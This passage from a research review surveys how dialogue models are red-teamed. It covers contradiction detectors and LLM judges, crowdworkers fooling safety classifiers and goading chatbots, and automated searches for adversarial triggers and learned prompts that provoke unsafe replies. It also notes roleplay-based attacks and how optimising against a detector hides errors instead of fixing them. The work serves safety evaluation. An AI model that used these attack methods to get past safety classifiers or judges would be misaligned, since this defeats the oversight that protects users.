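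### Rare contradictions and false alarms

Half of the dialogues in each main test set end in a contradiction, but contradictions are less common in normal conversations. When Nie and colleagues ran their detector on every bot reply in the 764 dialogues, only 381 of the 8,933 replies (4.3%) were contradictions, even though some of the workers had been trying to cause them.

The best detector found 74% of these contradictions, but only 24% of its flags were right, with about 280 correct flags and 900 false alarms. A few of the false alarms may be contradictions that the workers failed to mark, but the detector also flagged 5.5% of the utterances by the human speakers, who had less reason to contradict themselves. Reading only the flagged replies would save a developer a lot of time compared with reading everything, but counting the flags would overestimate the number of contradictions by a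 factor of about three.

The same detector is better at comparing chatbots. Across bots, the average score the detector gave a bot's replies had a correlation of 0.81 with the share of its replies that people had marked as contradictions, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. False alarms matter less here because a detector that overstates every bot's rate by a similar amount still ranks the bots roughly correctly.

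The detector is useful in this way only if nobody optimises against it. Nie and colleagues had BlenderBot produce several candidate replies and used the detector to choose a consistent one. With one method of generating candidates, the share of replies that the detector flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges considered contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. (These conversations included many contradictions by design, so the rates aren't typical of BlenderBot.) The selection had mostly replaced contradictions that the detector flagged with ones that it missed.

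### Training a detector on a chatbot's own contradictions

Yu and Sagae trained a detector on DECODE to reward their tester. They chose the whole-dialogue design because it made the training signal easier to produce. As described earlier, its F1 fell from 93.45 on human-written dialogues to 59.05 on human-bot ones, which is much the same pattern as in Nie and colleagues' results.

They then tried to close the gap by training a new detector on examples of a chatbot contradicting itself. To collect these, they took the openings of the human-bot dialogues and had a tester trained to provoke contradictions write the next message. BlenderBot replied, and the first detector labelled any reply it scored above 0.5 as a contradiction. The new detector did better than the first on the human-bot dialogues, with an F1 of 67.68, but worse on the human-written ones, where its F1 was 76.04.

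The improvement is hard to interpret. The new detector was trained on the same openings used to evaluate it, though not on the replies that people had labelled. Its training labels came from the detector it was meant to improve on, which was unreliable on this kind of dialogue. For comparison, Yu and Sagae trained a detector on examples in which BlenderBot wrote the messages itself, without any training to provoke contradictions. With the same openings and labeller, that detector reached 61.36. The openings and labeller therefore can't explain the remaining gain of about six points. The provoked replies are the obvious candidate, but the experiment can't show whether the gain would carry over to new conversations.

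An F1 of 67.68 is also only about one point higher than a program would get by flagging every dialogue. Half of the human-bot dialogues end in a contradiction, so that program would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7. The detectors may still be useful, since one that flags far fewer replies and is usually right can have a lower F1. Yu and Sagae give no precision or recall for the comparison, so the number of false alarms that came with the gain is unknown.

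A pairwise detector would have been a simpler remedy. Nie and colleagues' pairwise detector was almost 15 points more accurate than their whole-dialogue detector on human-bot dialogues, with no new data. Yu and Sagae mention this design but didn't use it, so their results don't show whether provoked examples would improve a detector that already performs better on chatbot dialogues.

### Language models as judges

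Developers can now use a general-purpose language model to detect contradictions. They give it the conversation and a written definition of a contradiction, and it needs no training on labelled examples. Unlike a pairwise detector, it can use the other speaker's turns, and the definition can exclude cases where a speaker openly corrects an earlier statement.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such judges on subtle faults. Each test has two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which may be a machine learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. One conversation is sound, and the other has a single reply with one of seven faults, such as dodging the question, inventing an answer or contradicting an earlier reply. The judge must identify the worse conversation, the faulty reply and the type of fault, and gets credit only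 if all three are right.

The contradictions are much subtler than "no kids yet". Under the generation instructions, each one must shift a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" becomes "one of several factors", and use different wording, so that a judge can't find the conflict by matching phrases. In the conversation without a contradiction, the assistant keeps its qualifiers the same or explains what has changed.

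Whether such a shift is a contradiction is debatable. The primary factor can also be one of several factors, so both statements can be true. But a careful reader would notice that the assistant has weakened its claim without admitting it, and a user who relied on the first version might feel misled. The example counts as a contradiction by the looser standard of what one consistent speaker would say, but not by the strict one. Two judges who disagree about it may be applying different standards rather than differing in skill.

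After automatic checks removed unsuitable examples, 96 pairs with a contradiction remained. On 94 of these, at least one of the 21 judges got everything right and at least one didn't. The judges split less often on pairs with invented answers, where all of them were right or all were wrong on 52 of 156. So some current models can catch the contradictions, but a developer can't assume that any given model will.

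The four strongest judges, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely confused contradictions with other faults. The four weakest often labelled contradictions as evasion, their usual answer when uncertain. Tang and colleagues conclude that weak judges can detect a faulty reply but not identify the fault. Such judges may be good enough for finding bad replies, but they would underestimate how often a model contradicts itself.

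Rewriting the instructions didn't solve this. Tang and colleagues studied the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, which came eleventh, and wrote four new versions of its instructions. One explained that a contradiction on a side issue still counts and isn't evasion. With all four, Opus 4.7 remained less accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original instructions. Tang and colleagues suspect that the newer model, which can adjust how long it reasons, settles on an answer too soon.

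The ranking also depends on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the published ones, and ranked second as a judge. When Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. A team that uses one model both to write contradictions and to detect them will probably overestimate how well that model detects them.

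Judges in the main test know that exactly one reply is faulty, which makes their task easier than monitoring ordinary conversations. They never have to conclude that nothing is wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often they would raise false alarms, the main weakness of the DECODE detectors. Tang and colleagues also ran a smaller trial of 100 pairs, in which judges scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10 and knew that it might be sound. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the faulty conversations more than four points lower than the sound ones, but the difference was less than one point for the three weakest judges. These averages cover all seven faults, so they don't show how reliably any judge would recognise a consistent conversation.

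### Contradictions spread over several replies

Some contradictions appear only when three or more sentences are considered together. Suppose a chatbot says that it lives with its sister, that its sister lives in Leeds, and that it has never been to Leeds. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. A detector that compares sentences two at a time would miss the contradiction even if it judged every pair correctly.

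Salla and colleagues check such sets of claims with a solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true at once. They wrote 390 short case files about matters such as schedules and access rules, each with five to eight related questions. For each question, a language model decides whether the facts of the case prove a statement, disprove it or do neither. The model then translates its answer into logic, and the solver tests it together with the facts and all the previous answers. If they cannot all be true, the solver identifies a group of answers that conflict, and the model revises one or more of them, preferably the latest.

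Checking and revising raised the share of cases with a consistent set of answers from 56% to 94% but changed little in how many individual answers were correct. A model could also become consistent by answering "unknown" to everything, much as a chatbot can pass a safety test by refusing every request, but Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed.

The method works better for questions with three permitted answers than for conversation. Each remark in a chat, including jokes, hints and half-answers, would have to be translated into a logical statement before a solver could check it. Translation errors could create contradictions that the speaker never made or hide real ones.

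## What do crowdworkers find and miss?

Before researchers automated the search for bad replies, they paid crowdworkers to do it. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually without specialist training. Their work also shaped later automated tests. For example, Yu and Sagae trained their safety judge on data from two of the projects described here.

### Fooling a safety classifier

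Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tested a classifier that labels messages as safe or offensive, rather than a chatbot. They first trained it on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier would label as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would not be OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online.

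Workers could earn up to five points in a round, with two tries for each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. The points had no cash value. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the classifier on them and had workers try to fool the new version. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. To keep the messages varied, the team gave workers a topic half the time, from a list of 1,365 that included bowling and Gouda cheese.

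The team also asked crowdworkers simply to write offensive messages, with no classifier to fool. Annotators then read 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which:

| Property of the message | No classifier to fool | Written to fool the classifier (round 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Contains profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Contains other offensive words | 12% | 5% |
| Contains negation | 12% | 23% |
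| Uses figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Is sarcastic | 3% | 6% |

The original classifier already caught most swearing, so the workers had to find subtler ways to offend. This became harder as the classifier improved. Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

In another round, workers had to continue a conversation between two people, and the average score rose again to 2.89. The classifier had been trained only on single messages, and the workers could now offend by implication. For example, when one speaker said that they loved to read, a worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count.

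Retraining made the classifier more robust. On unseen messages from the first three rounds, the final version reached an F1 of 67.6 (out of 100), compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of messages written without a classifier to fool. On Wikipedia comments, the final version's F1 was 78, slightly below the original's 83.

### Goading a chatbot

Xu and colleagues used a similar design to test chatbots. A worker and a chatbot took 14 turns, seven each, with the worker going first. The worker had to talk naturally while trying to provoke an unsafe reply. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, less than 10% of the population, less than half, or more than half. Three other workers later checked the labels.

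The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 conversations and almost 79,000 utterances. About 40% of the utterances are offensive, and chatbots produced about a third of those. Most of the chatbots were versions of BlenderBot, some with added safety measures.

The data helped make BlenderBot safer. Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of the conversations, had different systems reply to them, and asked three people to judge each reply. BlenderBot alone gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time. A filter trained on older data raised this to 87%, and one also trained on the new conversations raised it to 94%. The last filter had an advantage because some of its training data came from the same kind of task as the test.

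In Xu and colleagues' statistical analysis, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation, or roughly fivefold from the chatbot's first reply to its seventh. The team attributes this to workers gradually discovering the weaknesses of the chatbot they were talking to. It could also be that conversations that turn hostile tend to stay hostile, and the analysis doesn't separate the two explanations.

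### Testing Anthropic's assistants

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers in the United States make 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, or weights, and there were four types of each size:

- The plain model saw one example of a conversation before it replied.
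- The prompted model saw 14 examples in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies, from which a trained scorer selected the two least harmful.
- The model trained with human feedback had learned, through reinforcement learning, to give replies that the scorer rated highly.

Workers began each attempt by briefly describing what they planned to try. They then talked to a randomly assigned model, usually for up to four exchanges. At each step, the model produced two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and used these choices to train the scorer. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). On average, workers reported success in about 35% of attempts.

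The study is best known for finding that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they got larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The finding holds for the scorer's rating of the worst reply in each conversation, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the models trained with human feedback had also learned to maximise that same scorer's ratings. Such a score can improve much more than human judgements do, as happened with Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector. The larger models may have been safer, but the workers' ratings don't confirm it.

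On both measures, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to break, though often because they were evasive. The 14 examples of good behaviour made little difference on either measure, even though Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed messages had suggested that they reduced toxic replies. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the fixed messages were less adversarial than the workers' messages. If so, the workers exposed a weakness in this safety measure that the easier test had not.

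The workers also tried to elicit many kinds of harmful replies. Hate speech, discrimination, violence and bullying were common subjects. Workers made 916 attempts to obtain personal information, and small groups of attempts concerned animal abuse and subtle misinformation. Among the five most common subjects, workers succeeded relatively often with nonviolent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating.

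### Hostile messages and repeated questions

Yu and Sagae object that crowdworkers rely on simple tricks and so expose mainly superficial problems. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue gives this some support, since more than 42% of its conversations contain at least three unsafe or inappropriately probing messages from the worker, and only about one in six contains none.

Hostility was also effective. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of the workers' offensive messages, but to only 12.9% of their safe ones. Yu and Sagae conclude from the 12.9% figure that unsafe messages caused the "vast majority" of unsafe replies, but that also depends on how many messages of each kind the workers sent.

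The dataset's counts imply that about 54% of the workers' messages were offensive. In every 100 messages, the 54 offensive ones would draw about 18 unsafe replies and the 46 safe ones about 6, so about three quarters of the unsafe replies followed an offensive message. Workers drew the remaining quarter, more than 2,000 replies, without being openly offensive, though some of these safe messages probably came after earlier hostility in the same conversation.

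Testing with hostile messages is reasonable because real users send them. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may abuse a chatbot without provocation in about one conversation in ten. But the workers' conversations overrepresent this hostility, since about five in six contained offensive messages.

Better instructions can change what crowdworkers find. Many workers began by swearing at the chatbot, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The odds that a worker's message was offensive fell by about 30%. The odds of an unsafe reply doubled according to the workers' own labels, but rose by only about 20% according to labels from the people who checked their work. The new instructions may have led workers to mark subtler replies as unsafe, including many that others found acceptable.

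The evidence that crowdworkers use simple tricks is weaker for contradictions. Yu and Sagae looked at 100 messages from the human-bot conversations in DECODE, the contradiction dataset, and found that 15% were repetitive questions about something the chatbot had already said. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, but even at 22%, most messages would not use this trick.

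### A few people made most of the attempts

About 50 of the 300 or so workers in Anthropic's study made about 80% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 620 attempts each, compared with about 30 for the others. The dataset therefore reflects the habits of a small group much more than the number of participants suggests.

Some of the workers' habits were poor. Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and received a fixed payment for every five conversations, which gave them a reason to work fast. Ganguli and colleagues found that some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the insult's first letter. A worker could produce many attempts this way from a single idea.

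Having a few workers do much of the work also has advantages. Xu and colleagues found that workers who went on to do many tasks were already better than average at provoking unsafe replies in their first task, and that workers improved further as they did more. A limit on examples per writer, like the one in DECODE, would have stopped the most skilful workers early.

When a small group of workers writes many of the attacks, this affects the variety of attacks more than it affects comparisons between models. Ganguli and colleagues repeated their analysis with an adjustment for each worker's ability, and the main results didn't change. But the adjustment can't add the ideas for attacks that another 50 prolific workers might have had.

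One remedy is to assign topics more systematically. In *STAR* (2024), a program writes each tester's instructions by filling a template with different combinations of parameters. The instructions may specify a rule in the safety policy, such as the one against hate speech, and a demographic group to target. The group can be defined by race, gender or both, so the tests cover combinations that few testers would choose unprompted.

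The number of combinations grows quickly. Five labels for race and three for gender give 15 pairs, and adding six for religion would give 90 three-way combinations. Each combination would need enough attempts to produce a meaningful failure rate.

Detailed instructions can also discourage unexpected ideas. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, and reviewers who later sorted a sample of the attempts by subject often had to use the label "Other". But the open instructions left gaps. The team found no attempts to make the models write malicious programs, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining assigned topics with free exploration, which seems sensible because each would cover some of what the other misses.

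### Who the testers are and what they know

According to *STAR*, very few reports on red teaming document the demographics of the red teamers. Anthropic's study is an exception, although only 115 of the 324 workers answered its survey. Of these, 94 identified as white and one as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. None were under 25, and about two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking annotators in the United States and warn that this isn't enough for other languages and places.

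Ganguli and colleagues collected the survey anonymously, so they couldn't check whether workers from different backgrounds differed in what they tried or how well they succeeded. Such differences seem plausible, since people who have heard a particular slur or stereotype all their lives may recognise it in forms that others miss.

Researchers could match testers and raters to the groups concerned, for example by having Muslim raters judge replies about Muslims. This would ease the problem with majority votes described earlier, but members of the same group would still sometimes disagree.

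Crowdworkers may also lack the expertise to judge the replies they get. Some workers asked Anthropic's models how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether those workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. A worker may report success because the reply sounds confident, even though a chemist would see that the recipe couldn't work. A worker may also overlook a correct and dangerous detail in an otherwise dull reply.

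Ganguli and colleagues propose having outside specialists test models in their own fields, or letting workers flag attempts that only an expert can judge. They point to the image generator DALL·E 2, whose testers were experts chosen by field. Those experts reported problems with copyright and trademarks, which Ganguli and colleagues' own study didn't cover. This is only weak evidence that experts look for different problems than crowdworkers do, because image generators may raise copyright and trademark problems more often than dialogue models.

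Knowing a dangerous subject is also different from knowing how to break a model. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had become known online for breaking language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most participants worked in software or research, but one was an artist and another managed inventory for a cannabis farm.

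Inie and colleagues interviewed volunteer testers and identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The volunteers worked mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and they learned from one another by sharing results. Crowdworkers paid by the task have less reason to spend an evening on one difficult idea. But volunteers are hardly more representative. Nearly all of the participants were men, partly because of how the researchers found them and partly because only four of the twelve people they approached who weren't men agreed to an interview.

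### Did the attempt succeed?

It is also uncertain which of the testers' attacks succeeded, because people rate the same conversation differently. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attempt on the same five-point scale as the worker who made it. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when only ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success.

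To see what 0.49 means, suppose that two raters each call 35% of attempts successful. If they chose at random, they would agree about 55% of the time:

$$0.35^2 + 0.65^2 = 0.545$$

A kappa of 0.49 means that they achieve about half of the possible improvement on chance:

$$0.545 + 0.49 \times (1 - 0.545) \approx 0.77$$

They would still disagree about nearly one attempt in four. A failure rate based on workers' judgments of their own attempts could therefore change considerably if someone else judged them.

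Agreement rose to 0.55 when the analysis left out the worker who had made the attempt. One possible reason is that this worker knew what they had been trying to achieve. They might have rated a rude reply as a failure because they wanted something worse, or a mild one as a success because it had taken an hour to get.

Xu and colleagues found a similar level of agreement when at least three workers labelled utterances by type of offence. Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale, was 0.41 for the types and 0.53 for the simpler choice between offensive and safe. The simpler choice raised agreement in both studies but removed the information about how bad a reply was.

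### Cost and distress

Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of their crowdworkers at \$60,000 or more, about \$1.50 per attempt. They estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to \$15 or more per attempt. Paying the workers less would therefore have reduced the total only slightly. A second study would probably cost less because it could reuse the interface and instructions.

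Yu and Sagae call this kind of collection "extremely expensive" and impractical for newly trained models. A large company could still afford to repeat Anthropic's study for each major release, but a university group that trains a new chatbot every month could not.

The work can also upset people, since testers must think of harmful requests and read the replies. After interviewing professionals who work with disturbing content, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers clearly about what they might see, let them choose their own subjects, and recommended regular breaks. The researchers considered reviewing other people's conversations riskier than testing, because reviewers can't choose the subjects, so they gave this task to a smaller group with whom they had closer contact. These reviewers earned at least \$20 an hour regardless of output, could preview a conversation and skip it, and shared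 a chat channel with the researchers.

The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), the average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional, and all 49 responses came from 15 people who had stayed in the job and knew the research team. People who found the material unbearable had probably left before answering. The ratings also don't show how doing such work full time for years affects people.

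Some measures that protect workers reduce what a test covers. If workers can avoid subjects that disturb them, few may choose child abuse or self-harm, and both were among the less common subjects in Anthropic's sample. Assigning those subjects would fill the gap but take away the choice that protects the workers. A project could ask for volunteers for each difficult subject, although this would again leave a few people doing most of the work.

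### Test messages age with the model

Messages that people write to break one version of a model may not break the next. In Dinan and Humeau's project, a classifier trained on first-round messages reached an F1 of 72 on unseen messages from that round, but only 32 on messages from the third. By then, the workers were trying to fool a stronger classifier and had changed their methods. A developer who tested only on first-round messages would have thought the original classifier much more robust than it was.

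Collecting new messages for every model avoids this problem but makes the models harder to compare. While Xu and colleagues were collecting their data, workers drew offensive replies from BlenderBot 29% of the time and from versions with a safety filter as little as 10% of the time. The team warns against ranking the chatbots by these figures because the workers' skill and experience varied during the project, so its own comparison used the same 180 conversations for every system.

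Ganguli and colleagues reduced the problem by assigning workers to models at random. This works when all the models are available at once, but it can't make this year's testers comparable with those who tested an older model two years ago. To get both fresh attempts and a fair comparison, a developer has to test the old model again alongside the new one, which costs more.

While testing the company's models informally, Anthropic's staff had found that a model trained with human feedback would produce offensive replies if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of the 38,961 attempts in Anthropic's released dataset used this method. A few months after the dataset came out, as Inie and colleagues describe, people were using social media to share ways to break new models within hours of each major release.

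## How can a search learn messages that trigger bad replies?

Crowdworkers learn by trial and error which messages make a chatbot misbehave. A program can do the same if it has a score for how close each message came to success. The first such programs started with a bad reply chosen in advance and searched for a message that would produce it, without using a judge of unsafe replies.

### Searching for a chosen reply

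He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, compiled a list of 1,000 malicious sentences, such as "shut up" and slight variations on it, and tried to make small dialogue models produce them. Some of the models were trained on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and others on telephone conversations or film subtitles.

The search was white-box. It started from a random message and went through it one word at a time. At each position, it used the gradient to pick 100 promising replacement words, tried each one, and kept the best. It repeated this process over the whole message until nothing improved.

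When the models always chose the most probable next word, the search found no messages that made the support or telephone models produce any of the malicious sentences. For the film models, whose training data contained many hostile lines, it found messages that triggered 3% to 7% of them. To check that the search worked, He and Glass also gave it 500 ordinary replies that a support model was known to produce. It found a message for 65% to 83% of these, depending on the model, so it would probably have missed some malicious replies too.

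Chatbots usually draw their words at random, so He and Glass also used a looser test. They counted a hit if the model assigned the words of a malicious sentence, on average, at least as high a probability as the words of real replies. Even when its messages had to be plausible English, the search found hits for about 49% of the malicious sentences on the list with the support models and 60% with the film models.

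These hits are weak evidence that a user would ever see a hostile reply. For one support model, the threshold was about 2% per word, so a four-word sentence plus its end marker could count as a hit with a probability of roughly three in a billion. The chance of seeing some hostile reply is higher than that, because such a reply can take many forms and most exact sentences are improbable in open conversation.

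In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a second model, without access to the chatbot's internals, to write a message that might produce a given reply. They rewarded this model according to how similar the chatbot's actual reply was to the desired one. In a follow-up, *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020) also searched for messages that would make a chatbot use a particular word. They succeeded with 65% of 200 common words but only 30% of 50 malicious ones, even though they let the search run longer on the malicious words.

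In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single string that would trigger bad output when placed in front of any text. They began with a repeated filler word and used gradients to replace it piece by piece. They targeted GPT-2, an early language model that continues text rather than holding a conversation, and searched for a string that would make thirty hand-written racist statements more probable. The search produced six word pieces that make no sense together. Of 100 continuations, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The string also worked on a larger version of GPT-2 that had not been used in the search.

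Neither approach suits contradictions. "I have two cats" is a good reply unless the chatbot has already said that it has no pets, so nobody can list contradictory replies before the conversation begins. A string designed to work in any context is not tailored to the earlier claim that a contradiction depends on. The similarity score in the two studies by Liu and colleagues averages numerical representations of the words in each sentence, so it would also treat the contradictory sentences "I like dogs but not cats" and "I like cats but not dogs" as identical.

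The results are also a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter. Hardly anyone would type the nonsense string by accident. The messages in Liu and colleagues' experiments were fluent, but a search that targets a preset list of replies can find only the failures on that list.

### A learned state in front of the conversation

Yu and Sagae used a judge to identify bad replies, so they didn't have to choose any in advance. To make each test message fit the conversation so far, they had BlenderBot write the messages as well as the replies.

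As BlenderBot reads a conversation, it represents each word by lists of numbers called hidden states. When it writes a new word, it draws on the hidden states of earlier words through a mechanism called attention. Yu and Sagae placed an extra, artificial hidden state before the conversation and trained only that. BlenderBot's own weights stayed frozen. Each round of training with rewards has four steps:

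1. BlenderBot reads the artificial state and the conversation, and writes the user's next message.
2. The program removes the artificial state.
3. BlenderBot reads the conversation with the new message at the end, and replies as it normally would.
4. A judge scores the reply, and the program adjusts the artificial state to raise future scores.

The artificial state starts as a copy of the state for the start-of-sentence marker, so BlenderBot at first writes the same kind of message as usual. Training gradually changes its messages, but it keeps all of what it learned about English and conversation. The state is gone by the third step, so the reply comes from the unmodified chatbot that a user would talk to.

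The method needs little compute. Yu and Sagae used a compressed version of BlenderBot with 365 million parameters. They used rewards to train the state for unsafe replies, which took under two hours on one consumer graphics card, with 60 steps of 512 examples each, or about 31,000 in total.

BlenderBot had two drawbacks as a tester. It was usually polite, and it tended to drop the subject and ask whether the other person had a pet. The artificial state had to counteract both habits before BlenderBot could produce a provocative message that followed from the conversation.

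### Training with gradients

Yu and Sagae tried two ways of training the state. The first uses gradients, which require the message to change gradually as the state changes. But BlenderBot chooses whole words, so a small change in the state either leaves a word as it was or replaces it with another.

To get around this, Yu and Sagae left the artificial state in place while BlenderBot wrote its reply during training. The state could then influence the reply directly through attention, so the gradient could run from the judge back to the state without passing through the choice of words in the message.

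But during training, the state can make the reply worse directly. In use, the state is absent when BlenderBot replies, so it can affect the reply only through the message it helped to write. Training may therefore produce a state that makes BlenderBot rude directly but doesn't produce messages that provoke rudeness on their own.

This version's judge was also weaker, because it took BlenderBot's hidden states as input instead of finished text. It reached an F1 of 69 (out of 100) on unsafe replies, compared with 77 for the text-based judge. On contradictions in human-written dialogues, it scored 86, compared with 93 for the text-based judge.

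Another option is to replace each chosen word with a weighted blend of words, dominated by one of them. The weights can change smoothly, so a gradient can pass through the message. Yu and Sagae tried this technique, called Gumbel-softmax, in a preliminary study with GPT-2 and saw little difference. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) later built a method on it and used it to learn six-token messages for a two-billion-parameter version of Google's dialogue model LaMDA.

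The success rate depended heavily on how the replies were classified. With the simplest version of the method, the classifier used in training rated 71% of the messages successful, but a larger, separate classifier rated only 33% successful. The figure fell to 12% when the separate classifier was given only the reply, without the message. Wichers and colleagues found that the search sometimes produced an unsafe message that led the classifier to label a safe reply unsafe.

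Adding a penalty for unnatural messages raised the separate classifier's figures to 86% with the message and 62% without it. When Wichers and colleagues reproduced Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, it scored only 11% and 12%. That comparison somewhat favours the gradient method, because it counts repeated messages only once. The gradient method ran 200 separate searches, while the reinforcement learning method drew all 200 messages from one trained tester, which could lose points by repeating a message that worked. The gradient searches also had no earlier conversation, so they couldn't have looked for contradictions.

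### Training with rewards

Yu and Sagae's second version uses reinforcement learning. It removes the artificial state before BlenderBot replies, in training as well as in use, so there is no mismatch. The judge reads the finished reply and returns a score, and no gradient has to pass through the message. The reward is

$$R(x) = r(y) - \mathrm{KL}(x)$$

where $x$ is the message, $y$ is the reply, and $r(y)$ is the judge's score for the reply. The second term is the KL penalty described earlier, which here compares how probable BlenderBot finds the message with the artificial state and without it. The strength of the penalty starts at 0.2 and adjusts automatically during training to keep the drift near a set level.

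The tester can easily earn this reward by sending hostile messages, which tend to draw hostile replies. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later confirmed this tendency in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*. They took 38,472 messages that crowdworkers had sent to chatbots and collected ten replies to each from the chatbots BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2. Messages with higher toxicity scores generally drew more unsafe replies, but all three chatbots gave fewer unsafe replies to insults than to threats, even though the insults were more toxic on average.

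Yu and Sagae therefore added a penalty for hostile messages:

$$R(x) = r(y) - \mathrm{KL}(x) - w\,r(x)$$

The new term, $r(x)$, is the same judge's score for the message, and $w$ is its weight. This score is a logit, the raw number that a classifier computes before converting it to a probability. It can be negative, so a message that the judge rates as clearly safe gets a small bonus instead of a penalty.

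Suppose the tester has written two messages with the following invented scores, and $w$ is 0.2, the value Yu and Sagae used:

| | Hostile message | Polite message |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for the reply, $r(y)$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| KL penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Judge's score for the message, $r(x)$ | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Reward without the hostility penalty | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Reward with the hostility penalty | 1.1 | 1.6 |

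The hostile message draws the worse reply, so it scores higher without the hostility penalty. The penalty lowers its score by 0.6 and raises the polite message's by 0.4, which puts the polite message ahead. Training would then make messages like the polite one more likely.

The penalty discourages hostility but doesn't forbid it. If the hostile message had drawn a reply with a score of 3.0, its reward would have been 2.1, still the highest. A larger $w$ would prevent this, but Yu and Sagae found that training progressed more slowly with values of 0.5 and 1.0.

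### Results for unsafe replies

For the safety test, Yu and Sagae took three-utterance excerpts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the collection in which crowdworkers had goaded chatbots. They trained on one part of the collection and evaluated on another. Three native English speakers who had passed a short qualifying test rated about 150 examples for each method. They also rated the messages from 1 to 5 for fluency and fit with the conversation.

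| Method | Unsafe replies (raters) | Unsafe replies (judge) | Unsafe messages (raters) | Unsafe messages (judge) | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot with no artificial state | 9.21% | 22.41% | 16.45% | 23.64% | 3.98 |
| Gradients | 21.71% | 30.96% | 26.97% | 66.67% | 3.01 |
| Rewards | 22.37% | 32.63% | 23.68% | 49.30% | 3.53 |
| Rewards with hostility penalty | 26.32% | 30.57% | 17.11% | 39.48% | 3.88 |

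The raters' columns give the share of examples they considered unsafe. The judge's columns give the average probability it assigned to "unsafe", so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

All three methods drew more unsafe replies than BlenderBot's usual messages, which it writes without the artificial state. With the hostility penalty, the share of unsafe replies nearly tripled, from 9.21% to 26.32%, while the share of unsafe messages hardly changed. The messages also read almost as well as BlenderBot's usual ones.

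The percentages are consistent with a sample of 152 examples, in which unsafe replies rose from 14 to 40. If the examples are independent, the approximate 95% intervals are 6% to 15% for BlenderBot alone and 20% to 34% for the method with the penalty, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance in which examples the raters saw. The ranking of the three methods is much less certain, because the two versions that used rewards differ by only six unsafe replies.

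The totals also help show whether polite messages drew any of the unsafe replies, which matters more than the averages. With the hostility penalty, the raters found 40 unsafe replies but only 26 unsafe messages. Even if every unsafe message drew an unsafe reply, at least 14 unsafe replies must have followed acceptable messages. The totals for the other methods don't guarantee this, since unsafe messages were at least as common as unsafe replies.

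The judge gave the highest score to rewards without the hostility penalty, but the raters found the most unsafe replies with it. The two versions differ only slightly on both measures, so this disagreement may be due to chance. Or the version without the penalty may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes a little more.

The gradient method worked better than its mismatch would suggest, probably because hostile messages tend to provoke hostile replies. A state that pushes BlenderBot towards hostile language affects the message as well as the reply, and the message can still have its effect after the state is gone. The judge gave this method's messages an average 67% probability of being unsafe. They were also the least fluent, and Yu and Sagae noticed nonsensical words among them.

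### Working backwards from an unsafe reply

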